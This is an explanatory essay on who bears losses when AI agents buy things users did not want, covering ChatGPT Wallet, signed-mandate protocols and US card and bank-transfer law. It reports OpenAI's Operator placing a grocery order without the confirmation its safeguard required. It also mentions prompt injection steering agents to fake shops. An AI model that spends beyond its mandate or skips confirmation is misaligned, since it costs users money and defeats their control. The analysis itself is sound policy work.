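# Who pays when an AI agent makes an unintended transaction: provider liability as a basis for trust, and what it would cost

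## How an AI agent comes to spend someone's money

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a user, with some freedom in how it does so. For example, it can book a flight that a chatbot could only recommend. In 2025 and 2026, technology and payment companies began giving agents the means to pay, so that a person can ask for a winter coat or a seaside holiday and have the agent choose and buy it. Like people, agents make mistakes. They may buy the wrong thing, go beyond their instructions or be misled by a deceptive web page, and someone then loses money.

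One proposal for making agents trustworthy is to have the provider, the company that supplies the agent to the user, compensate the user for a purchase that went wrong and recover the expected cost through its prices. Judging this proposal requires knowing who handles a payment between the user's request and the merchant's bank account, because each party sees a different part of the payment and could have stopped a different kind of mistake.

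### Agents that can buy

ChatGPT Wallet is the most prominent product of this kind at the end of 2026. OpenAI launched it on 13 November with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It works through "dots", OpenAI's personal agents. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users, but only a small share of them can use the wallet, which opened to US subscribers on the Pro plan who are 18 or over and have an eligible US-issued card.

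Access has widened quickly since then. *OpenAI Brings Dots to Its $20 ChatGPT Plus Plan* (Levytam, 2026) reports that OpenAI began offering dots to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December. Two days later, the wallet started to reach US Plus subscribers who hold American Express consumer or small-business cards, according to *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026). Plus subscribers outside the United States can therefore have a dot but no wallet for it.

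ChatGPT Wallet is OpenAI's second attempt at a purchasing feature. The company wound down an earlier one, Instant Checkout, the same year, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet to Let AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026). Other firms sell the payment part separately. In July 2026 the payments company MoonPay announced PayBox, a wallet that users plug into ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. It can handle flights, restaurant reservations and Amazon orders, among other things, according to Fortune (2026). Not all agent payments run on cards. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare has announced wallets that hold stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. As of August, users could only claim a name for a wallet, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* (2026).

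Even a capable agent may be unable to complete a purchase, because some merchants and banks block agents. Amazon stops agents from buying on its site, and United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase blocks agents from shopping with card details that customers have given them. Even so, American Express reported in October 2026 that 62% of merchants expected shopping agents to have a moderate or significant effect on their business within a year.

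### One purchase, from instruction to settlement

Suppose a user asks a dot to find a child's winter coat, size 8, for less than $80. OpenAI is both the provider and the model developer, the company that trained the model the agent runs on. Those roles often belong to different companies. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* describes a firm that sells a shopping assistant powered by another company's language model. As the provider, the firm chooses the assistant's tools and decides what it may do without asking. The model developer shapes how the model behaves in general, but it may have no dealings with the shopper and may see little more than the text that the provider's software sends to the model. PayBox involves an additional company, since MoonPay supplies the wallet and OpenAI or Anthropic supplies the assistant.

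The dot searches, chooses a coat and adds it to a cart on the merchant's website. It then has to stop while the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card. To approve the order, the user has to pass a security check, for example by scanning their face or a finger. The approval leaves a record of the purchase the user authorised.

The card network, such as Visa, issues a payment token only after this. The token is a substitute for the user's card details, with its own card number, security code and expiry date. It works on a shop's checkout page like any other card, and the network matches it to the real card. The agent and the merchant never receive the real number, so a thief who breaks into the merchant's database won't find it there. The token protects the card number from theft, but it doesn't prevent the agent from buying the wrong coat.

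The merchant now has an order and a token that works as a card number. Its fraud software may still reject the order, since many retailers have spent years tuning that software to keep bots out. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, expects merchants to have to do most of the adjusting. If the order passes, the merchant sends the token and the amount to its acquirer, the bank that handles its card payments, usually through a payment processor such as Stripe or Adyen. The acquirer sends a request to the card network, which swaps the token for the real card number and forwards the request to the issuer, the bank that gave the user the card. The issuer checks the account and any signs of fraud, then approves or declines the payment.

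All of that takes seconds, and no money has moved yet. Settlement comes later, when the issuer pays the acquirer through the network and the acquirer pays the merchant. The user sees the charge on the monthly bill. American Express is partly an exception because it deals directly with both merchants and cardholders, so one company can be issuer, network and acquirer. OpenAI is also testing a variant, limited to selected marketplaces, for sellers who build their shop into ChatGPT. ChatGPT passes a token straight to the seller's server, and the seller's own processor collects the money.

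No one in this chain sees the whole purchase. The merchant knows what it sold and controls the price, delivery, returns and customer service. The issuer usually sees only the merchant, the amount and the payment history, which helps it detect a stolen card but not a coat in the wrong size. The network writes the rules that bind the banks and records which token belongs to which card. The user and the provider have the user's actual request, "size 8, less than $80".

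*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives a simple example. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 and not to buy it. The agent buys it. When the user challenges the charge, the retailer can produce an order from the user's account, the provider can produce the instruction, and the payment service can produce the charge. Each record may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. Part of the problem is standing permission. The user may have linked the agent to the shop account weeks earlier, and the credential issued then (an access token, not a payment token) still lets the agent check out, even if the current instruction is only to look. The retailer sees a valid credential and fills the order.

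### Approving a purchase and approving an instruction

ChatGPT Wallet's security check would have caught the shirt order if the agent had to pay through the wallet. The user would have seen the order awaiting approval and refused it. Requiring approval for each purchase lets a person check it just before the money is spent. This is a good safeguard against errors that are visible on the screen, such as a wrong item, a wrong total, or a purchase nobody asked for.

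User approval is less effective against errors that aren't visible at checkout. A cart with one coat at $74 looks the same whether or not the agent overlooked an identical coat at $50. A fingerprint shows that the right person approved the purchase, but not how carefully they read it. The record of approval protects the user when an agent pays without permission, but it can count against a user who approved a purchase and regrets it.

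ChatGPT Wallet leaves the user's existing card protections in place for what OpenAI calls "eligible disputes". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026), a summary of the announcement, gives a defective item as an example. American Express likewise keeps its cards' benefits and protections, subject to their terms. If a coat arrives torn, the user can dispute the charge as with any other card purchase, and may get the payment reversed (a chargeback). If it arrives intact and exactly as ordered, but isn't what the user had in mind, those protections apply only if the dispute counts as "eligible".

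OpenAI intends to drop the check on every purchase eventually, though it has given no date. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) quotes the company as saying, "we expect users to be able to delegate purchases entirely to their agent". Users would approve purchases in advance within a spending limit, category or period of time that they set, with biometric checks and records of the authorisation. Visa and OpenAI had outlined a similar arrangement in June. Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's coding agents buying extra computing services on their own within limits that the user defines.

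Under that arrangement the user approves an instruction, and the agent later decides which purchases fall under it. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who also runs an AI company, thinks the change is inevitable and right. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (2026), she argues that an agent that needs approval for every purchase is only a faster checkout button. She also acknowledges that card payments rest on the assumption that a person decides to buy at the moment of payment, which is no longer true under delegation.

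The mandate is the user's recorded instruction about what the agent may buy, for how much and on what conditions. Somebody has to translate it from ordinary language into limits that a computer can enforce, and the translation can be wrong. Luitel proposes that the provider show the user the translated version for approval before the agent starts, so that anyone investigating a dispute can compare it with the original words. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a scheme for signed mandates, already records approved limits but doesn't specify who bears a loss. The limits can also miss some unwanted spending. Cloudflare's spending controls, as InfoQ describes them, apply to single payments and not to sequences, so ten payments can each pass even if the user would not have agreed to the total.

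Wagman gives the example of a family holiday with a $5,000 budget. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's own agent that removes the checked bags. The spending stays within the budget, and every merchant delivers what the agent ordered.

### Liability, compensation, indemnity, guarantee and insurance

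Suppose one of those plane tickets cost $400 and the airline will not refund it. Someone might pay the user $400 for any of several reasons. People who discuss agents tend to use the terms for these reasons interchangeably, but the reasons differ in whether the user can demand the money and whose money it is.

| Term | Meaning | The $400 ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Legal liability | A duty to pay that a court will enforce, whether it comes from statute, case law or a contract | A court orders the provider to pay the user |
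| Voluntary compensation | A payment that nobody could have compelled | The provider refunds the user as a gesture of goodwill, and may refuse the next user |
| Indemnity | One party's contractual promise to cover a specified loss of another | The provider's terms promise to cover agent errors, or the model developer promises to cover what the provider pays out |
| Guarantee | In the strict sense, a promise to meet someone else's obligation if that person does not | The provider owes the $400 and fails to pay, so a bank that stood behind it pays instead |
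| Insurance | A contract under which an insurer takes a premium and pays if a defined, uncertain event happens | An insurer pays the user, or reimburses the provider, under a policy already in force |

The categories overlap. A company that promises an indemnity in a binding contract is liable on that promise. A company's terms may also require the user to indemnify the company by covering its losses. "Guarantee" has a looser everyday sense as well, as in a money-back guarantee, where a seller promises a remedy if its own product disappoints. PayPal's buyer protection is close to that sense. When PayPal agreed in October 2025 to put its wallet into ChatGPT, Bloomberg's *PayPal Reaches Deal to Put Digital Wallet Into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* (2025) listed buyer and seller protections among the services it would bring.

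Insurance is the term most often confused with liability. A provider that buys insurance against its agents' mistakes still owes whatever it owed before, and the policy only determines where the money comes from. Even without insurance, a provider may be fully liable, though the user then has to worry about whether it can pay.

Stern and Greenwood point out that an AI agent cannot be liable for anything because it is software and not a legal entity. The company that operates it might be liable. Under US law, a court could find that the customer had appointed the company to act for them, much as a house buyer appoints an estate agent, and the company would then owe the customer a high standard of loyalty and care. Stern and Greenwood say only that such a relationship may exist. A court would consider, among other things, the terms the customer accepted and how the customer set up the software.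 Stern and Greenwood also suggest that a third company could take on the legal role for a provider, as a "merchant of record" in the payments industry already accepts some liability for goods that another firm makes.

ChatGPT Wallet's card protections come from the card companies, and keeping them in place is not a promise to pay for an agent's mistakes. They were developed for buyers who chose the goods themselves. On Wagman's holiday, the tokens worked, the issuer approved genuine charges and the airline flew on the ticketed date. That leaves open who pays when a payment works as designed but the user did not want it.

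## What counts as an unintended transaction

An unintended transaction is any payment an agent makes that the user did not want on the terms the agent accepted. That definition covers both a thief's spending spree and a hotel too far from the beach, but the same party could hardly have prevented both. What went wrong determines the evidence a user would need and who could have stopped the payment. This section separates five cases, using the child's winter coat as the example.

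| Case | Example | Evidence that would prove it | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger uses the agent or its credentials | A thief logs in to the user's account and has the agent send coats to another address | Login, device and approval records that don't fit the user | The provider, wallet or issuer, by checking identity; the user, by guarding the login |
| The agent breaks an explicit instruction | The user sets a limit of $80 and the agent pays $95 | The recorded instruction beside the order | The provider; also the merchant or wallet, if the limit reached them |
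| The agent misreads an ambiguous instruction | The user asks for "a coat for school" and gets a smart wool one that can't go out in the rain | The user's original words, and anything the agent asked or repeated back | The provider, by having the agent ask; the user, by saying more |
| A third party deceives the agent | Hidden text on a web page steers the agent to a fake shop | The page as the agent saw it | The deceiver; the provider, by limiting what a web page can make the agent do |
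| The agent does as told and the user regrets it | The coat is exactly as described and the child hates it | An order that matches the instruction | The user |

A regretted purchase falls outside the definition, because the user wanted it when the agent paid. The table includes it because it looks like the others on a card statement, and a user who regrets a purchase has a motive to call it a mistake. The legal meaning of "unauthorised" doesn't match the table's rows.

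Theft is the most familiar problem, but a thief who gets into a user's agent may not need a card number, because the agent can shop with cards already on file. The first version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lists this as account takeover and directs investigators to the authentication signals from the session and from when someone signed the approval.

Deception occurs when somebody else corrupts a genuine request by the right user. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, treats such attacks separately from accidental harm caused by an agent's own misaligned actions. The two can be hard to tell apart afterwards unless the provider stored what the agent read, because both can result in the same order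 and a web page can change within the hour.

Ambiguous instructions are harder to classify. Stern and Greenwood imagine an agent that books a customer into Paris, France, when she has a conference in Paris, Texas. If she typed "Paris, Texas", the agent broke an instruction, but if she typed "Paris, for the conference", it misread one, although her earlier messages might have settled which Paris she meant. In another version of their example, the agent leaves the French hotel a note saying that the guest is coming for the conference in Texas, so the hotel could have noticed the mistake too.

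### The eggs that nobody approved

The best-known real case is from February 2025. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, was trying Operator, an early OpenAI agent that carried out tasks on websites. He asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. Operator needed his logins to search the grocery delivery services. Fowler didn't consider at the time that those logins also gave it access to the cards he had saved there.

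Operator found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. Instead, it switched to Instacart, stopped sending messages and placed an order, and a dozen eggs arrived at his door. The *Instacart* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the charge as $31.43 and the date as 7 February.

Operator's purchase of eggs for Fowler was an out-of-mandate transaction. The agent had access to his money, but OpenAI's safeguard required it to get his confirmation before buying, and it broke that standing rule, on which he was relying. The safeguard is a better guide here than the wording of Fowler's request. The user in Luitel's shirt example said not to buy, but Fowler's quoted request contained no such ban. He asked for a search, but he also mentioned delivery, supplied an address and let the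 agent fill a cart, so someone defending Operator could say it misread his instructions.

OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. It promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations in which the model should ask, so its remedy covered both readings. OpenAI kept the confirmation rule in later products. According to AARP, the American organisation for older people, OpenAI says ChatGPT's agent mode asks permission before making a purchase.

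Fowler's case was easy to prove because he could show what he had asked for and OpenAI admitted the error. Instacart had presumably seen only a logged-in customer with a saved card. A provider that wanted to dispute the claim could have argued over what "I can have delivered" meant, and nobody had written down beforehand what the agent was allowed to do.

### How signed mandates work

AP2 creates such a record before the agent pays. Its first version, which Google announced in September 2025, had three kinds of mandate. The intent mandate recorded the user's conditions for a purchase made while the user was absent. The cart mandate recorded the user's approval of a finished cart. The payment mandate showed the card network and issuer that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

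AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay, and it goes to the wallet that holds the user's card, the merchant's payment processor and, where one is involved, the card network. Either mandate can be open, meaning it sets limits for a purchase the agent has yet to choose, or closed, meaning it applies to one cart. The old cart mandate is now roughly a closed checkout mandate, and the old intent mandate is roughly an open one.

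The mandates rely on digital signatures. A signature is a code computed from a document with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check which key produced it and whether the document has changed since. When the user is present, a purchase goes like this:

1. The merchant signs a description of the cart, including the items and the price.
2. The agent passes the purchase to a "trusted surface", a screen that shows it to the user, collects approval (with a fingerprint, say) and signs both mandates.
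3. The wallet checks the payment mandate and releases a payment token.
4. The merchant checks that the cart the user approved is the cart it offered, then starts the payment.
5. The merchant and its processor return signed receipts.

Both mandates include the same hash, a short code computed from the merchant's signed cart. Changing the cart changes the hash, so a thief can't attach an approved payment to a different order. The trusted surface has to run on ordinary code with no language model, because AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection and therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker.

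If the user is going to be away, they approve open mandates in advance. In the documentation's example, the user allows the agent to buy one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers, women's size 9, from one named shop for no more than $200. The permission expires after an hour, and it contains the agent's public key so that another agent can't use it. When the agent finds the sneakers at $199, it signs the closed mandates with its own key and sends them with the open ones. The merchant checks the cart against the limits on shop, product and quantity, while the wallet checks the payment against the limits on amount and payee. Either can refuse and ask for the user's direct approval.

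A payment mandate can also restrict the choice of card, the payment date and how often the agent may reuse the mandate. Unlike Cloudflare's limits on single payments, it can set a total budget for repeated payments.

Mastercard has a related scheme called Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, presents it as a tamper-resistant record that links the cardholder's identity, the instructions and the resulting purchase. The draft specification, Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), builds this record in layers:

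| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The credential provider | The user's email address, the last four digits of the card and the public key of the user's device | About a year |
| 2 | The user's device | The final purchase, if the user is reviewing it; otherwise the limits and the agent's public key | About 15 minutes for a final purchase; 24 hours to 30 days for limits |
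| 3, only if the agent acts alone | The agent | The final payment, for the network, and the final cart, for the merchant | About five minutes |

Each layer specifies the key that must sign the next one, so an investigator can trace an order from the agent back to the user and from the user back to the card. "Buy these 3 tennis balls for $5.99" needs only the first two layers, because the user has already decided every detail of the purchase. "Buy me a racket and some balls under $300 from Tennis Warehouse" needs all three.

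Google and Mastercard have contributed the two schemes, AP2 and Verifiable Intent, to the FIDO Alliance, a standards body. Its chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, describes them as complementary. He says AP2 standardises how a user's consent is defined and communicated, while Verifiable Intent standardises how other parties verify it.

### What a signature can prove

Stern and Greenwood's best example for testing these schemes is a shopping assistant that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. If the user signed for a quantity of one, AP2 requires the number of items in the cart to match, so the merchant's software should reject the order. If the order went through anyway, the records would show that the user approved one mug and the agent bought 100, and the merchant would have skipped its own check.

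But the result depends on what the mandate contains. A spending limit alone would let 100 mugs through if the limit were high enough. If the agent had put the product code for a carton of 100 on the list for approval, an order for one carton would pass. The agent might also write "100" into the mandate, and the user might sign without reading it. The first version of AP2 has a similar scenario, in which the agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user approves the cart. The signed cart is then the key evidence, and it helps the merchant because it shows that the user approved the wrong item, even though it doesn't show that they noticed the mistake.

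That version of AP2 also covers an agent that buys something in the user's absence and violates the signed limits. Its list of scenarios omits wrong purchases that stayed within the limits but that the user never saw. Wagman's $5,000 family holiday is one of these, and it also doesn't fit neatly into one row of the five-way table.

The agent that booked flights for the wrong weekend broke an instruction if the user gave the dates, but the proof may exist only in the conversation. AP2's date limit wouldn't catch the error because it governs when the payment happens, not when the plane leaves. The hotel 40 minutes from the beach is a misreading if the user asked for somewhere "near the beach", and closer to regret if they never mentioned the beach. If the airline's agent concealed the removal of checked bags in its counteroffer, that was deception, but if it stated the change plainly, the user's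 agent bargained badly. The airline's signed cart could show a fare without bags, but not how the airline's agent had presented the offer.

Better mandates can fix some of this. Wagman suggests including conditions such as "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", which would have stopped the flights before payment. AP2 lets developers add new types of limit, provided they define exactly how a computer should evaluate each one. Refundability is a reasonable candidate, but much of what people want from a holiday, such as "somewhere the children will like", can't be defined that exactly. Under Verifiable Intent, even ordinary product details can go unchecked, because the machine checks cover the amount, payee and merchant, while brand, colour and size are only "informational context". A coat in the wrong size could therefore pass if the size appeared only in the description. AP2's sneakers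 avoid this problem because their product code includes the size.

Wagman writes that "Authorization to spend is not authorization to judge." A signature can prove what the user approved, but not that the agent understood the user's preferences, acted in the user's interest or was free of outside incentives. A signed cart for the $74 coat doesn't show that the agent overlooked the identical one at $50. Finding out whether the agent searched badly or favoured a shop that was paying for placement would require a record of the search, which the provider is most likely to have.

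According to AP2's documentation, checking the limits caps the possible loss when an agent chooses poorly or is tricked by a malicious product. For the holiday, that cap is $5,000. The figure is useful to anyone who promises to compensate users, but it doesn't help them decide whether a particular claim is valid.

Circumstances can also change after the user signs. A draft specification posted with the IETF, the internet standards body, points out that Verifiable Intent's limits don't tie a purchase to conditions at the time the agent acts. An agent could buy a ticket to a conference that had been cancelled that morning, and every signature would still be valid. Whether that counts as the agent's mistake or the user's bad luck depends on whether anyone expected the agent to check that the conference was still on.

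It also matters whose key signed the mandate. Under AP2, the signature can come from a credential that an outside issuer gave the user, or the provider can show the purchase in its own app and sign with its own key once the user approves. The provider must keep that key out of the agent's reach, but a user who denies having approved the purchase would still be disputing a record that the provider itself produced.

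Banks see the payment but not the request behind it. Signed mandates help only partly, because both schemes protect privacy by showing each party only the details it needs. To resolve a dispute, someone has to recombine the payment and shopping records. AP2 specifies how to check that the two belong together, after which they can serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw".

### Why compensation needs a written trigger

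Suppose a provider promises to compensate users whenever its agent "makes a mistake". Fowler would have had a strong claim, since OpenAI itself called the purchase a mistake. The family on the wrong holiday could say they never wanted the trip, but the provider could reply that the agent stayed within budget. At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). That rule is also ambiguous, because "instructions" could mean the limits the user signed or everything the user typed.

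A trigger is the written condition that obliges someone to pay once it is met. The simplest trigger would be a breach of a signed limit. Computers can check that easily, and it would cover the 100 mugs, but it would leave out most of the holiday. It would also reward providers for vague mandates, because the agent drafts the mandate in AP2, and a provider that pays only for broken limits saves money when the agent records fewer limits.

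At the other extreme, the provider could pay whenever the user says the purchase wasn't what they wanted. That would cover the holiday, but also every coat a child turns out to hate. Under a middle course, a person or another AI system would compare each disputed order with the user's original words and judge whether a sensible assistant would have bought it or asked first. This test would probably cover the wrong weekend, but the hotel would be open to argument. Reviewing a claim carefully could also easily cost more than a small purchase, such as the $31 order of eggs.

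Whichever version a scheme uses, the parties need to agree on it before the agent acts, because afterwards each will know which wording favours it. Under the Agentic Risk Standard proposed in *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a signed agreement sets out the task and its constraints, the criteria for success, the procedure for evaluating the result and the deadlines for claims. A third party that has agreed to cover a loss pays on "explicit failure triggers". Wagman argues for settling such things early on commercial grounds, because companies can price and insure a risk once it is clear who bears it.

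The trigger must also specify which records are used to decide a claim and who must keep them. AP2's specification does not cover how mandates are stored or retrieved, and its mandates need not include the conversation in which the user explained what they wanted. For the family on the wrong holiday, that conversation is the main evidence, and the provider they are claiming against may hold the only full copy.

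## Who bears the loss under present law and contracts

If nobody has agreed on a trigger in advance, existing law and contract terms decide who pays for an unintended transaction. In the United States, much depends on how the user paid, because debit and credit cards come under different statutes, both written decades before software could make purchases. These statutes protect consumers well against theft, but much less when a user's own agent makes a mistake, such as buying the wrong coat. The legal test is whether whoever made the payment had authority to make it, and a user who connects an agent to an account has usually given it some authority.

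### Debit cards and bank transfers

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its detailed rules, Regulation E, cover payments from a consumer's bank account, including debit card purchases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which publishes the regulation with official comments on how to apply it, lists three tiers of consumer liability for unauthorised payments: up to $50, up to $500, or no limit. The tier depends mainly on how quickly the consumer reports the problem. Someone who loses a debit card and tells the bank within two business days usually risks $50 at most, while someone who ignores a bank statement for more than 60 days can lose everything a thief takes after that. Carelessness, such as writing the PIN on the card, doesn't raise the limits.

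All of this applies only if the payment was unauthorised. CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines an unauthorised transfer as one made by someone other than the consumer, "without actual authority to initiate the transfer", from which the consumer gets no benefit. It excludes any transfer by a person who "was furnished the access device" by the consumer, unless the consumer has told the bank that the person no longer has permission. An access device is a card, a code or another means of getting into the account, so a banking password counts.

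The official comments apply this to a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority they were given. If a man lends his brother a debit card to buy milk and the brother buys a television, the man is "fully liable" for it. An agent that has the user's card details and pays $95 for a coat when the limit was $80 seems to be in much the same position as the brother.

One difference is that an agent isn't a person, and the exception applies only to persons, which Regulation E defines as human beings or organisations. This probably doesn't help the user. If the agent is only a tool, the user made the payment, and a payment by the user can't be unauthorised. If the provider made the payment through its software, the user gave the provider access, and the exception applies. A better argument might be that the user never handed over an access device. Fowler gave Operator his login to a grocery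 service where the card was already saved. It is unclear whether a shop login counts as a "means of access" to a bank account, although in practice it worked as one.

Opinions differ on how settled the law is. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm's analysis from June 2026, calls the question of liability between user and bank "largely settled". On its reading, a user who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is liable for the resulting transactions unless the bank had notice that the permission had ended or broke its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association is more cautious, writing that the limits on consumer liability "may not apply when agents are involved". *New Reg E Liability* (2026), a note from the law firm Dickinson Bradshaw, warns banks that they could unintentionally end up "underwriting the risk" of agents' errors. No court or regulator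 has yet decided whether an AI agent counts as someone the user has authorised. Goodwin's reading fits the wording of the regulation best, at least for an agent that overspends.

Cases where an attacker deceives the agent are harder, because the user's protection may depend on how the attacker takes the money. The official comments count a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it got the access device from the consumer through fraud. If hidden text on a web page persuades an agent to reveal the user's debit card number and a thief then uses it, the user has a good claim, because the user never gave the thief anything. But if the same text persuades the agent to pay a fake shop itself, the payment comes from software the user gave access to, and the exception probably applies.

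Businesses have even less protection, because Regulation E covers only personal and household accounts. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which is state law, governs commercial payment orders and all wire transfers. Goodwin explains that the bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and if the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally has to honour the payment even if nobody authorised it. A small firm whose bookkeeping agent pays a fake invoice could bear the whole loss.

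### What banks have added to their terms

In the autumn of 2026, several large American banks rewrote their customer agreements to cover outside agents. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) tells customers that requests made through a third-party AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The clause itself took effect on 24 November and is worded more strongly. According to *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026), the bank deems an agent's instructions to be "initiated and authorized directly by you". The bank doesn't screen what agents do, and the customer bears the risk even when somebody has manipulated the agent through prompt injection. The definition of an agent is broad enough to include a scheduled bookkeeping script.

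In *Bankerna*, a survey for the Swedish business site Realtid, Colliander (2026) found similar terms at other banks. JPMorgan Chase's terms, changed on 27 October, forbid third parties to log in with a customer's details, and a customer who lets an AI log in anyway takes on all the risks and losses. Citi holds the customer responsible even if the AI tool leaks the login or is hacked. PNC changed its terms in the same week as Citi, and Citizens emailed its customers much the same message.

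These terms change less than they appear to. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act forbids contracts that waive a consumer's rights under it, and Wells Fargo and JPMorgan both apply their terms only as far as the law allows. A bank may promise its customers more protection than Regulation E gives them, but not less. When an agent overspends, the new terms mostly restate a rule that already favoured the bank. But Citi would probably have trouble enforcing its clause on hacking against a consumer, because a transfer made by a thief who stole the login from an agent is still unauthorized, and carelessness in storing a login doesn't raise the limits on the consumer's liability.

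Wells Fargo has also added a requirement that customers who withdraw an agent's permission do so in good time, keep evidence of the withdrawal and show it to the bank on request. The customer remains responsible until the bank has notice. A spokesperson explained that customers can give and withdraw permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't see it. That is a fair point, and Regulation E also holds customers liable until the bank has notice, but it doesn't require evidence that they withdrew permission.

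Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what would happen if a customer could show that they had told an agent to stop, but it carried on. Under Regulation E, the later payments are fairly clearly unauthorised if the customer also told the bank. If the customer told only the agent, the bank can still treat them as authorised. Users who disconnect an agent should therefore also tell the bank, though few would think to.

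Banks have been more lenient, or at least less explicit, about their own agents. Citi's new terms don't cover the bank's own AI agents. Wells Fargo's terms hold a customer who gives someone else access to an account responsible for what that person does there, including through the bank's own AI tools.

### Credit cards

The Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z limit a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, without the higher tiers that apply to debit cards. For many online thefts the cardholder owes nothing, because the official comments in CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* rule out liability when someone without authority orders goods over the internet using only the card number and other details printed on the card.

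The definition of unauthorised use is narrower than for debit cards, however. It covers use by a person who lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and only if the cardholder gets no benefit. State law determines whether each kind of authority exists. Actual authority is what the user told the agent it could do, such as buying a coat for less than $80. Implied authority covers what normally goes with the task, such as paying a standard delivery charge. Apparent authority exists when the user's own conduct gives a shop good reason to believe that the agent may buy. The purchase can then bind the user even if the user had privately forbidden it.

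Apparent authority is the main obstacle for the user in Luitel's shirt example, because the shop saw a valid credential and no sign of the instruction not to buy. The federal appeals court in Washington confirmed, in an opinion published on FindLaw, that the $50 cap applies only to "unauthorized use", so a finding of apparent authority removes the cap. In *Minskoff v. American Express* (1996), a federal appeals court in New York held that a cardholder who fails to examine his statements can give a dishonest employee apparent authority for later charges. A user who lets an agent shop for months without reading the bill may face the same argument.

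Under the official comments on credit cards, too, a cardholder who gives someone a card and permission to use it is liable for charges that exceed that permission, until the cardholder notifies the issuer. So if an agent exceeds its spending limit, the user's liability is roughly the same as with a debit card.

The two regulations may treat payments by deceived agents differently. For debit cards, the comment on fraud covers a thief who "obtained the access device from the consumer" by fraud or robbery. The credit card version also covers anyone who "otherwise initiated the transaction" by those means. A fraudster who plants hidden text that makes an agent pay a fake shop has arguably initiated the transaction by fraud, even without obtaining the card. That gives the credit card user an argument, though nobody seems to have tested it in court, and an issuer could reply that the agent initiated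 the payment.

An issuer must conduct a reasonable investigation before holding the cardholder liable. The comments suggest comparing the purchase with the cardholder's usual pattern, checking where the goods went and asking what the cardholder knows about the person who used the card. These checks are suited to detecting the use of stolen cards. None of them would flag an agent's mistake such as ordering a coat in the wrong size from a familiar shop for delivery to the cardholder's home.

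### Disputing the goods

Credit card users have a second protection that doesn't depend on whether the agent had authority. Under Regulation Z, they can dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. Goodwin thinks this makes it easier for consumers to back out of an agent's purchase. The user whose agent bought 100 self-heating mugs could refuse the delivery and tell the issuer in writing that they never accepted the mugs.

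The merchant could respond that the rule also refers to acceptance by "the consumer's designee". If an agent is a designee, its acceptance might count as the user's. This argument is weaker for mugs than for something an agent can receive on the user's behalf, such as a software licence, because confirming an order isn't the same as accepting the goods, which usually happens after delivery. The rule doesn't cover complaints about the quality of goods that the user has accepted.

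Another part of Regulation Z lets cardholders raise against the issuer most of the claims that they have against the merchant. A cardholder can withhold payment for a torn coat if the shop refuses to help. The conditions are strict:

- The cardholder must first try in good faith to settle the matter with the merchant.
- The purchase must cost more than $50 and take place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of home, with some exceptions for merchants that have ties to the issuer.
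- The amount can't exceed what the cardholder still owes for the purchase when first raising the dispute.

State law decides where an online purchase takes place, so it is hard to predict whether a purchase meets the distance requirement. Fowler's eggs, at $31.43, would have cost too little to qualify. A bigger limitation is that the rule creates no new claims against merchants. If a shop sends the smart wool coat it advertised, the user who wanted something waterproof has no claim against the shop, and therefore none to assert against the card issuer.

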